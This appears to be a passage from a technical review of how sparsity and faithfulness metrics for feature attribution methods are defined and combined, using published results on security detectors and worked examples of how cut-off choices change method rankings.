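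Taking absolute values first prevents this, but min-max scaling can still distort the result because it subtracts the smallest absolute score from every score. In vector 1, the nine scores of 0.1 become 0, and the area rises from 0.81 to 0.90, the maximum for ten features. The area for the toy detector's overconfident list rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

The papers differ in how clearly they settle this point:

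| Paper | Stated scaling | Does zero stay at zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Scores scaled to [−1, 1] | Yes, if divided by the largest absolute score |
| Drichel and Meyer | Absolute scores normalized to [0, 1] | Yes, if divided by the largest |
| Arreche and Abdallah | Scores normalized to [0, 1] | Open, since the steps do not mention negative scores |
| Rezaei and Liu | Scores min-max normalized to [0, 1] | Only if the smallest score is zero |

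Warnecke and colleagues use a window centred on zero, which only makes sense if the scores are scaled by division. Stretching the scores so that the smallest becomes −1 and the largest 1 would move the eight zeros of vector 2 to −1 and reduce its area to 0.

Rezaei and Liu do without a curve and define sparsity directly. With E(i) as the scaled score of feature i, their formula is

sparsity = [sum of (1 − E(i)) / (n − 1)]^β

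If β is 1 and the scores are absolute values divided by their maximum, this is the MAZ area times n/(n − 1). With that factor, an attribution with a single non-zero score gets exactly 1 instead of 1 − 1/n, which is another of their requirements. Min-max scaling meets that requirement only if the single score is positive. A lone −1 among nine zeros would get 0.11, so absolute values have to be taken before scaling.

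Rezaei and Liu found that most of their explanations scored between 0.90 and 1, which makes methods hard to tell apart, so they set the exponent β above 1 to spread the scores out. This never changes which method is sparser on a single input, but it can change which has the higher average. If one method scores 0.90 on each of two inputs and another scores 1.00 and 0.79, the first has the higher mean with β = 1 (0.900 against 0.895), but the second does with β = 2 (0.812 against 0.810).

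### The Gini index and the properties of a good measure

Signal processing has dozens of sparsity measures, and Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen of them. They start from the intuition that in a sparse list a few entries hold a large proportion of the total. Economists ask much the same about wealth, and four of the paper's six criteria come from the study of inequality. Hurley and Rickard did not test the MAZ area, but the closed form makes it easy to check:

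| Criterion | Requirement | MAZ area |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Shifting some score from a higher to a lower feature reduces sparsity | Only if the maximum falls |
| Scaling | Multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes nothing | Met |
| Rising tide | Adding the same amount to all scores reduces sparsity | Met |
| Cloning | Repeating the whole list changes nothing | Met |
| Bill Gates | Once one score is large enough, raising it further increases sparsity | Met |
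| Babies | Adding zeros increases sparsity | Met |

The area fails the first criterion because of the loss of information seen in vector 3. Moving 0.8 from that vector's second feature to its eight zeros, 0.1 to each, produces vector 1. This should make the vector less sparse, but the area stays the same because the mean and the maximum do not change.

A plain count of scores below one fixed threshold does much worse and meets only the babies criterion. Hurley and Rickard object that the count depends crucially on the threshold. MAZ fixes much of this. It scales the scores first, so the result doesn't depend on their units. It uses a share instead of a count, so cloning the scores doesn't change the result. It also sweeps over a range of thresholds, so there is no need to pick one.

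Only the Gini index met all six criteria. To compute it, sort the absolute scores in ascending order, so that c(1) is the smallest and c(n) the largest, and let T be their total. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 × sum over k of [c(k) / T] × [(n − k + ½) / n]

Small scores come first and get the largest weights. In vector 1, the nine scores of 0.1 have weights from 0.95 down to 0.15, which add up to 4.95, and the score of 1 has a weight of 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.495 + 0.05 = 0.545. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives 0.287, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.287 = 0.43. For vector 2, the index is 0.80. If the scores were sorted in descending order, the same formula would give −0.43 for vector 1.

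The Gini index is also an area. It is based on a curve that plots the share of the total score held by the lowest-scoring features against the share of features included, from none to all. If all scores are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it lies below the diagonal, and the index is twice the area between the two. Because the curve runs over the share of features, it needs no cut-off on the score scale, and no single score sets the units. In vector 1, the nine weak features hold 47% of the total, which keeps the curve fairly close to the diagonal. In vector 2, the eight lowest features hold nothing, so the curve stays at zero until all eight are included.

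An extreme score still raises the Gini index, as the Bill Gates criterion requires. If one of ten equal scores grows tenfold, the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.43 and the MAZ area from 0 to 0.81. If it grows a hundredfold, the index reaches 0.82 and the area 0.89. The Gini index therefore needs a far larger spike than the MAZ area to reach a high value.

Other measures do not all side with the Gini index. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the scores with the square root of their sum of squares, and it fails only the cloning criterion. Hurley and Rickard concede that this criterion is debatable, and it is irrelevant when the number of features is fixed, as it is when two methods explain the same input. Kurtosis, here the sum of the fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares, meets three criteria. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the features share the total, and lower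 values mean a sparser list. The three vectors compare as follows:

| Measure | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZ area | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Kurtosis | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shannon entropy in bits (lower is sparser) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Vector 1 ranks as the sparsest even more clearly under kurtosis than under the MAZ area, because taking fourth powers makes the scores of 0.1 contribute almost nothing. The disagreement is partly about what sparsity means. Vector 1 may suit someone looking for one standout feature, but the other two are better for discarding features without losing much of the total.

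Rezaei and Liu found such a disagreement for a model that classifies electrical devices. By entropy, the explanation by frequencies was simpler than the one by time steps (3.35 against 3.50), but by their own measure, the one by time steps was sparser (0.80 against 0.40). They prefer their measure because the explanation by time steps looks simpler when plotted. That explanation has twice as many features, many with tiny non-zero scores that add up in the entropy. They also object that entropy has no fixed upper limit, since its maximum grows with the length of the input.

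For feature attributions, Chalasani and colleagues chose the Gini index of the absolute scores, citing Hurley and Rickard's results. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used the index to compare eleven attribution methods on images. The Gini index also meets the babies criterion, so it has the same difficulty with empty inputs as the MAZ area. In Chen and colleagues' results, Integrated Gradients scored 0.918 on handwritten digits but 0.612 on pictures of clothing, with the same network architecture.

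Genomics offers some evidence on how often the two measures disagree on real data. Biologists use an index called tau to measure whether a gene is active in only a few tissues. As *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation* defines it, tau is Rezaei and Liu's formula with β = 1, each value divided by the maximum, and tissues in place of features. *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between tau and the Gini index across 18,234 genes. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* rates tau as the best measure overall and the Gini index as similar. It also finds that simple counts do well if the threshold is well chosen, although they tend to miss some tissue-specific genes. The two measures can therefore agree closely, but gene activity across a few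 dozen tissues may be distributed quite differently from attribution scores across thousands of features. An evaluator can easily check whether they agree on attribution scores, since both need only the list of scores.

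## What do the two areas say when they are used to pick a method?

Warnecke and colleagues introduced the two areas as a pair, to find out which explanation methods suit computer security. They compared gradients, Integrated Gradients (IG), LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on four detectors from earlier publications, which they rebuilt and retrained. Drebin+ is the Android detector with yes-or-no features, and DAMD is the one that reads bytecode:

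| Detector | Input | Replacement for a removed feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps, as yes-or-no features | 0 | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF documents, as 135 yes-or-no features | 0 | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android apps, as bytecode | An instruction that does nothing | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Snippets of source code, 50 tokens each | A vector of zeros | 90.8% |

The faithfulness areas are those under the descriptive-accuracy curves, and lower is better:

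| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

The sparsity areas come from the mass-around-zero (MAZ) curves, and higher is better:

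| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Gradients | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.816 | 0.867 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.416 | 0.612 |
| SHAP | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.813 | 0.757 |

### Is Integrated Gradients the best method?

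Warnecke and colleagues rank IG first and LRP second for faithfulness over all datasets. After also considering stability, running time and other criteria, they recommend both methods. The tables largely support their conclusions. IG has the best value in seven of the eight columns for single detectors, and on Drebin+, Mimicus+ and DAMD it leads on both faithfulness and sparsity, so choosing it for those datasets involves no trade-off between the two.

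Some of these leads are tiny, however. On Mimicus+, the areas for IG, LRP and gradients differ by at most 0.007 on faithfulness and 0.002 on sparsity. The paper reports that IG is up to 48% better on average, which is its lead over SHAP, the weakest method. Its lead over LRP is 5%. When the differences are this small, running time may matter more. On an ordinary processor, IG took about 0.11 seconds to explain an app for Drebin+, and LRP took 0.008 seconds.

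VulDeePecker is the exception, because LIME has the lowest faithfulness area there but ranks fifth of six on sparsity. The choice between LIME and IG therefore depends on how much weight each area gets. *Don’t Paint It Black* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, gives the areas to four decimals. LIME is ahead of IG by 0.0023 on faithfulness and behind by 0.0945 on sparsity, so in a weighted sum of the two areas, LIME wins only if faithfulness has more than 41 times the weight of sparsity.

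An evaluator who uses sparsity only to break ties would still choose LIME. But a lead of 0.0023 is weak evidence, because LIME works with random copies of the input. When Warnecke and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same VulDeePecker snippets, fewer than half of its top ten features stayed the same on average. Averaging over thousands of snippets evens out some of this randomness, but the tables don't include a measure of spread, so it is unclear whether LIME would keep its lead in another run.

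The two methods can also give different explanations even when their scores nearly tie. In one snippet with a buffer overflow, IG marks the call to wmemset as important evidence for the vulnerability, while LIME highlights the call to memmove and counts wmemset as evidence *against* it.

The earlier version also includes a baseline called Brute-Force, which the final tables omit. It removes one feature at a time and uses the drop in the output as that feature's score. On VulDeePecker it has a faithfulness area of 0.568 and a sparsity area of 0.846, better than LIME and IG on both. Judged by the two areas alone, the simplest method would be the best choice for that detector. However, Brute-Force has an advantage because it uses the same replacement values as the test. It also needs one run of the model per feature, which makes it slow on long inputs. An explanation took 0.21 seconds on VulDeePecker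 but more than eight minutes on DAMD.

### Averages over four detectors

The mean column can also be misleading. LIME has a better mean faithfulness than gradients (0.582 against 0.600), although gradients did better on three of the four detectors. LIME's mean is better only because of VulDeePecker, where it leads by 0.285. Someone choosing a method for a malware detector would do better to ignore the mean and look at the scores for the detector most like their own.

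The weak results of LIME, SHAP and LEMNA may partly reflect samples whose altered copies rarely changed class. All three methods need the detector to assign some altered copies of the input to the other class, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues required at least 5% of the copies to change class, and 66.3% of the Drebin+ samples failed this condition, compared with 44.9% for DAMD, 14.2% for Mimicus+ and 7.1% for VulDeePecker. LIME comes closest to IG on the two detectors with the fewest failures. Four detectors are too few to establish a pattern, but separate areas for the samples that met the condition would be useful.

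### How many features do the curves cover?

The text of the final paper does not state the largest k used for the faithfulness areas. *Don't Paint It Black*, an earlier version, mentions removing up to 40 features in a table caption, but its plots run to 40 only for Drebin+, Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker, and to 400 for DAMD. The faithfulness areas in the two versions agree to three decimals, so the final ones presumably cover the same ranges.

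These ranges cover very different shares of the input. Forty tokens are 80% of a VulDeePecker snippet, and 40 features are 30% of a Mimicus+ document. In the largest DAMD apps, which have 520,000 features, 400 instructions are less than 0.1%. The mean over the four detectors therefore combines results from removing most of the input with results from removing almost none of it.

In the malicious app example, a cut-off of 0.2 left 14 features with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA, so the DAMD sweep to 400 removes all of LRP's features but fewer than a fifth of LEMNA's. The low areas for IG and LRP show that removing 400 well-chosen instructions is enough to change the output substantially. LEMNA's area of 0.983 shows that its top 400 are usually a poor choice, but it doesn't show whether the important instructions appear further down its list.

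An analyst also can't tell from the sparsity areas how many features they would have to read. The MAZ area is 1 minus the mean scaled score, so LRP's area of 0.964 on DAMD corresponds to a mean score of 0.036. At most 18% of the features can then score above 0.2, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.036. In an app with 100,000 instructions, the number of features scoring above 0.2 could be anywhere from one to about 18,000.

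### Intrusion detectors and retraining

Arreche and Abdallah applied the same criteria to neural networks that detect attacks in network traffic. They compared IG, LRP and DeepLift, a method related to LRP that explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input. They used three datasets, in which each connection has 41 features (NSL-KDD), 78 (CICIDS-2017) or 29 (RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021).

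Unlike in the original removal test, they combine the scores from many samples into one ranking for the whole dataset, and they train a new model after removing the top k features. They do this for a few unevenly spaced values of k, and the curve shows the accuracy of the new models.

On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the rankings from LRP and IG. It also fell on NSL-KDD, particularly with LRP. On CICIDS-2017, it fell from about 0.85 to 0.79 with IG and DeepLift, but stayed level or rose with LRP. Arreche and Abdallah conclude that LRP consistently outperformed IG and DeepLift, but their own description of the CICIDS-2017 curves contradicts this, and they report no areas.

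If they had kept the original model, a flat curve would suggest that LRP had picked features the model didn't use. With retraining, it may just mean that the removed features were redundant. For example, the main features of CICIDS-2017 include both the standard deviation of the packet length and its square, the variance. A new model that loses one can learn to use the other. Arreche and Abdallah similarly suggest that hidden relationships among the features keep the accuracy high. The test then measures how much useful information is left in the data, so a method can fail it even if it correctly identified what the original model relied on.

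Redundancy alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell with the other two rankings, though. Part of the difference may be chance. When Arreche and Abdallah computed the rankings for CICIDS-2017 three times, only 55% to 65% of the top 20 features appeared in all three runs, depending on the method. Another possible cause is that they add up the IG and LRP scores over all samples. If they kept the signs, a feature that is strong evidence for an attack in some connections and against it in others could have a total near zero.

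On CICIDS-2017, IG and LRP gave sparser explanations than DeepLift, but removing LRP's top features did not lower the accuracy. Of the three methods, only IG did well on both criteria, so choosing it does not require weighing sparsity against faithfulness. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, DeepLift was slightly sparser, but Arreche and Abdallah rate IG and LRP as more faithful overall, so the choice depends on how much each property matters.

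### Multiplying the two areas

Many evaluators report the two properties separately and leave it to readers to weigh them. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), for example, uses fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and the MAZ curve as separate measures, along with stability and speed. Drichel and Meyer went further and combined the areas in one score:

combined score = sparsity area × (1 − faithfulness area)

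They compared 20 methods on classifiers that assign a domain name to the malware family that generated it. The faithfulness areas cover the removal of one to ten characters. One version of the test deletes each character, which shortens the name, and the other replaces it with the padding symbol, which keeps the length but produces names unlike any in the training data. Four of the methods show how the choice of score matters:

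| Method | Faithfulness, deleting | Faithfulness, replacing | Sparsity | Product, deleting | Product, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.128 | 0.259 | 0.751 | 0.655 | 0.557 |
| B-cos | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| LRP, alpha-2-beta-1 rule | 0.198 | 0.392 | 0.791 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.599 | 0.506 | 0.463 |

B-cos explains a redesigned version of the network, while the other methods explain the original. When characters are replaced, B-cos is the most faithful of the 20 methods and LRP with the alpha-2-beta-1 rule is the sparsest. IG has the highest product, although it ranks only seventh on faithfulness and fifth on sparsity. Drichel and Meyer did not choose by the product alone, and they kept five methods for further work, including all four in the table.

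The product of the sparsity area and 1 minus the faithfulness area depends on relative changes in the two, so it stays the same if one doubles and the other halves. With replacement, moving from B-cos to IG multiplies 1 minus the faithfulness area by 0.93 and the sparsity area by 1.16, so the product rises by about 7%. On VulDeePecker, the product is 0.357 for IG and 0.320 for LIME. To match IG, LIME would have to lower its faithfulness area from 0.571 to about 0.52.

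A method that is sparse but unfaithful gets a low product, but it can still get a middling average. On DAMD, gradients had almost the same sparsity area as LRP but were much less faithful. Averaging the sparsity area with 1 minus the faithfulness area gives 0.55 for gradients and 0.73 for LRP. Multiplying them gives 0.13 and 0.48, which better reflects that a short list of instructions is of little use if they are the wrong ones.

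But percentages depend on where each scale has its zero, and neither scale has a natural one. The faithfulness factor is zero only if the output stays at 1 throughout. Removing ten characters would normally lower the output even if they were ranked at random, so a random ranking would also score above zero.

The sparsity scale is just as arbitrary, because counting the padding would raise every sparsity area. The published areas, from 0.57 to 0.79, suggest that Drichel and Meyer left the padding out. If they had counted it with scores of zero, and 16 of the 253 characters in every padded name were real, the sparsity areas would be 0.984 for IG and 0.978 for B-cos. These are practically equal, so faithfulness would decide the result. With replacement, B-cos would win by 0.782 to 0.729, although the scores of the real characters would be the same.

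The published products also multiply areas that have already been averaged over many names. A method might give a sparse but useless explanation of one name (areas of 1 for both sparsity and faithfulness) and a faithful but dense explanation of another (areas of 0 for both). Both explanations are bad, and each has a product of 0. But both areas average 0.5, so the method scores 0.25. Computing the product for each name before averaging would avoid this.

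### Faithfulness plotted against sparsity

Researchers have also combined faithfulness and sparsity by putting them on the axes of one curve. They did this for graph neural networks, whose input is a set of items and the links between them. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) had already developed a framework for evaluating explanations of such networks when they are used to find software vulnerabilities. In *Detecting Complex Multi-Step Attacks with Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain attacks in a graph of logged events, such as logins and file copies, by selecting earlier events that led to the detection.

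Their fidelity score compares the network's output for the selected events with its output for the whole graph, and higher is better. They define sparsity as the number of selected events divided by the total number of events, so a higher value means a longer explanation, despite the name. They plot fidelity against sparsity and report the area under the fidelity-sparsity curve (AUFSC). The AUFSC resembles a sufficiency or insertion area because it averages how well selections of different sizes preserve the evidence for the prediction.

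Liu and colleagues compared their own system, Trace2Vec, with three other methods. On a set of attack logs called ATLAS M5, with the largest training set, the results were:

| Method | Fidelity | AUFSC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace2Vec | 1.657 | 1.449 |
| TGNNExplainer | 1.332 | 1.129 |
| PGExplainer | 0.742 | 0.610 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.714 | 0.646 |

PGExplainer has higher fidelity than GNNExplainer but a lower AUFSC. The same reversal occurs in all six experiments on the ATLAS data. The cause is hard to determine because Liu and colleagues don't state the explanation size at which they measured the single fidelity figure.

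The AUFSC gives every explanation size the same weight, which determines how it trades fidelity against sparsity. Suppose one method has a fidelity of 0 until it selects 20% of the events and 1 from then on, so its area is 0.80. Another method has a fidelity of 0.85 at every size, so its area is 0.85 and it scores higher. Someone who needs a complete explanation and can read 20% of the events should still prefer the first method, but the second is clearly better for someone who can read only 10%.

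Like other removal tests, the AUFSC depends on the order of the attribution scores, not their sizes, so it cannot replace the MAZ area for an analyst who uses the scores to decide where to stop reading.

In the experiments on CERT, a dataset of simulated insider attacks, Trace2Vec has slightly lower fidelity than the other three methods when the explanation contains 10% of the events, and higher fidelity from 20% upwards. It has the largest AUFSC in every experiment, but an analyst who reads no more than a tenth of the events would do slightly better with one of the other methods.

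## What do the range and spacing of cut-offs do to the ranking of methods?

In the CERT experiments, stopping the sweep at 10% of the events would have moved Trace2Vec from first place to last, even with the same logs, network and explanations. Two curves with five points each are enough to show how the choice of cut-offs can reverse a ranking.

### Two curves, either winner

In the earlier worked example with five features, method A ranks the most important feature first, but only method B has all three important ones in its top three. The total drop in the output is:

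| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Drop with B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A's lead | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

Changing nothing but the cut-offs in the average can make either method the winner:

| Cut-offs averaged | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.425 | 0.375 | A |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
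| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | B |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | A |

The first three rows differ in range. The last row covers the full range but skips k = 3 and k = 4, where B is furthest ahead. The methods always tie at k = 5, because all the features have been removed by then, so adding that cut-off to k = 1 and k = 2 only shrinks A's lead from 0.05 to 0.03.

The trapezoidal rule doesn't correct for the gap in the grid. With measurements at k = 0, 1, 2 and 5, it gives A an area of 0.56 and B an area of 0.55, whereas the complete curves have areas of 0.52 and 0.62. The straight line from k = 2 to k = 5 leaves out B's jump at k = 3.

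### Why the curves have to cross

All these averages and areas are weighted sums of the heights of a curve, and no weight is negative. The difference between two methods is therefore

score of A − score of B = sum over all cut-offs k of w(k) × [A(k) − B(k)]

where w(k) is the weight of cut-off k. If A is at least as good as B at every cut-off, no range or grid can put A behind. If the curves cross, each method is ahead somewhere, and an evaluator who puts enough weight there will make that method the winner. The range determines which cut-offs get any weight at all, and the spacing affects how the weight is shared among the rest.

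In the example, A wins if 0.15 × w(1) is larger than 0.05 × w(2) + 0.40 × w(3) + 0.20 × w(4). If the last three weights are equal, A wins only if w(1) is more than 4.3 times as large as each of them.

The ranking by area changes later than the curves cross. B is ahead at k = 2, but A still has the better average over k = 1 and k = 2 because of its large lead at k = 1. The curve's height at the last cut-off and its average up to that cut-off can therefore rank the methods differently.

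Curves often cross when methods are close in quality. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested attributions on synthetic images whose relevant pixels were known. One test, Sensitivity-N, perturbs sets of N pixels and measures how well the sum of their attribution scores matches the model's output. In a harder version of the task, the curves for Grad-CAM, occlusion and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) crossed several times. The researchers then ranked the methods by their average over all values of N, but a different set of values could have produced another order. The ranking also agreed much less with the known relevant pixels than it had in the simpler version.

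### The ranges in use

Published sweeps end anywhere from less than 1% of the input to all of it. The usual argument for a short sweep is that people only look at the top features. Another is that the inputs become less natural as more features are removed. A full sweep avoids the choice of an end point, but it includes many cut-offs that no reader would use.

Some papers explain their choice of cut-offs. In *Doctor XAvIer*, Ngai and Rudzicz (2022) studied a network that diagnoses patients from 549 features, mostly symptoms mentioned in conversations with a doctor. They plotted its accuracy against the share of features removed, stopping at 20%. They took this limit from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of an outcome comes from 20% of its causes, and conceded that the figure is "just an estimate".

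Over this range, Integrated Gradients had a smaller, and therefore better, area than Shapley values for all seven groups of diagnoses. For influenza, the area was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and 0.95 for Shapley values, on a scale where 1 is the highest accuracy. With the Shapley ranking, accuracy therefore averaged 95% of its maximum as up to 110 features were removed. The areas don't show whether that ranking would have matched Integrated Gradients after 20%, and the Pareto principle can't settle this because it gives no information about how many features this network uses.

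Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, averaged over the top 10 features. They chose this number "arbitrarily", but warn that a very small number would make the scores too sensitive. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, also removed up to 10 of the 47 features that describe a shipment of medical supplies. For a language model that answers questions about a text, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, masked up to 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words).

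Full sweeps remain common too. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that process scanned documents, removing 1% of the input at a time until nothing was left. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which is about finding feature rankings with the best possible area, defines its curves at every number of features.

| Source | Cut-offs | Last cut-off as a share of the input |
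|---|---|---|
| Ozyegen and colleagues | Every k from 1 to 10 | 1% or 3%, depending on the dataset |
| Samek and colleagues | Every k from 0 to 100 regions | 15.7% |
| Ngai and Rudzicz | From 0 to 20% | 20% |
| Lan and colleagues | 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20% | 20% |
| Balfaqih and Arief | Every k from 0 to 10 | 21% |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 50% |
| Arreche and Abdallah | k = 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 70 | 90% on CICIDS-2017 |
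| Saifullah and colleagues | Steps of 1% | 100% |
| Edin and colleagues | One word at a time | 100% |

A score's name doesn't show its range of cut-offs. The "A" in AOPC stands for "area", but *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes AOPC as the average drop in the predicted probability after a change to the top k% of features. It uses one value of k, so the score is a single point on the curve.

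### Uneven spacing

Many grids have closely spaced cut-offs at the start, where the curves tend to change most. The effect depends on the arithmetic. In a plain average, every cut-off counts equally, so a cluster of small cut-offs gives the top of the ranking more weight. Under the trapezoidal rule, a cut-off counts in proportion to the distance between its neighbours, so the same cluster makes the start of the curve more precise but adds no weight to it. For DeYoung's five cut-offs, the weights are:

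| Cut-off | Plain average | Trapezoidal rule from 0 to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |

The three smallest nonzero cut-offs get 60% of the weight in the plain average but only 29% under the trapezoidal rule. DeYoung's method is the plain average multiplied by a constant.

Choosing between a plain average and the trapezoidal rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method has drops of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 at cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and another has drops of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.80. The first method scores higher with a plain average (0.44 to 0.43), but lower under the trapezoidal rule (0.48 to 0.58). Evaluators using either calculation could truthfully report that they measured comprehensiveness at the same five cut-offs.

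Lan and colleagues compute the area with the trapezoidal rule and divide it by 0.20, the length of their range. This gives the 1% cut-off a weight of 12.5%, half the weight of either the 10% or the 15% cut-off.

### Shares, counts and rounding

A cut-off at a fixed number of features covers a different share of the ranking when inputs differ in size. In Arreche and Abdallah's grid, k = 25 covers 32% of the features in CICIDS-2017, 61% in NSL-KDD and 86% in RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021. The cut-offs at 50 and 70 exceed the number of features in the last two datasets. In the forecasting study by Ozyegen and colleagues, ten features are about 1% of a window of electricity data (168 hours with six values each) but more than 3% of a window of store sales (30 days with ten values each).

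Switching between removing a fixed number of words and a fixed share of them can also change which method scores higher. Suppose a classifier depends on one key word in each of two texts, which have 10 and 100 words. Method A ranks the key word first in the short text and tenth in the long one. Method B ranks it second in the short text and first in the long one. If the evaluator removes the top two words of each text, the key word is removed from both texts under B but only from the short one under A. If the evaluator removes the top 10%, which is one word from the short text and ten from the long one, the key word is removed from both texts under A but only from the long one under B.

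Counts suit an analyst who always reads ten features, while shares suit a comparison across inputs of very different lengths. But shares have to be rounded to whole features, and on short inputs this can matter a great deal. The table applies DeYoung's percentages to the median lengths of three sets of texts used by Edin and colleagues:

| Text | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
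| SST2, 19 words | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| AG-News, 37 words | 0.37 | 1.85 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 18.5 |
| IMDB, 132 words | 1.32 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 26.4 | 66 |

For the SST2 text, an evaluator who rounds up removes one word at both 1% and 5%, so each method's choice of top word counts twice. An evaluator who rounds down removes nothing at either cut-off, so only the other three cut-offs can distinguish the methods.

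With five features, DeYoung's percentages correspond to 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 features. The plain averages for methods A and B then depend on the rounding rule:

| Rounding | Features removed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Down | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| To the nearest number, halves up | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| To the nearest number, halves to the even number | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

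B wins only in the third row. Python's built-in rounding function follows the rule in the fourth row, so a programmer who expects it to round halves up would get the opposite ranking without noticing. An input of five features is realistic, since the shorter Yelp reviews in Edin and colleagues' experiments have a median of five words.

### The long tail of a full sweep

Full sweeps also shrink the differences between methods on long inputs. Once the important features are gone, the output has little further to fall, so most of the curve is flat. Suppose the input in the worked example has another 995 features that contribute nothing, and both methods rank them last. B still wins, but averaging over the flat stretch reduces its lead from 0.10 to 0.0005 (0.9986 against 0.9981), which a table with two decimals would show as a tie.

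The tail can also decide the result. Suppose the feature that A removes third and B removes fifth is worth 0.049 instead of 0.05, and the missing 0.001 comes from a feature that A ranks sixth and B ranks last of all 1,000. A is then ahead by 0.001 at every step from the sixth to the 999th. These leads add up to 0.994, which is more than the 0.502 that B gains over the first five steps. A now wins by 0.9981 to 0.9976 because of a feature worth only a thousandth of the output. A sweep that ended at k = 10 would still favour B by a wide margin.

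A short sweep avoids dilution but leaves out everything after its last cut-off. A method that ranks an important feature just past that point scores no higher for it than a method that ranks the same feature near the bottom.

### Signs of reversals in published results

Ozyegen and colleagues come close to testing the effect of range, although that wasn't their aim. They explained forecasts with SHAP and with omission, which scores a feature by the change in the forecast when its average value replaces it. One test averages the change in the forecast over the removal of the top 1 to 10 features, with higher values better. The other records the share of features that have to go before the forecast changes by 10%, with lower values better. The results for features that raised the forecast include:

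| Model and data | Change over top 10: SHAP | Omission | Share needed: SHAP | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, electricity | 0.114 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| LSTM, store sales | 0.095 | 0.085 | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Time-delay network, electricity | 0.001 | 0.003 | 64.2% | 88.3% |
| Boosted trees, electricity | 0.071 | 0.063 | 34.8% | 47.7% |

For the LSTM, a network with a form of memory, SHAP does better than omission over the top 10 features but needs more removals to reach a 10% change. For the time-delay network on electricity data, omission does better over the top 10 but needs more removals to reach a 10% change, though the changes over the top 10 are so small that the first result is weak evidence. The two tests disagree in six of the study's 12 comparisons between SHAP and omission, counting both datasets and the features that lowered the forecast.

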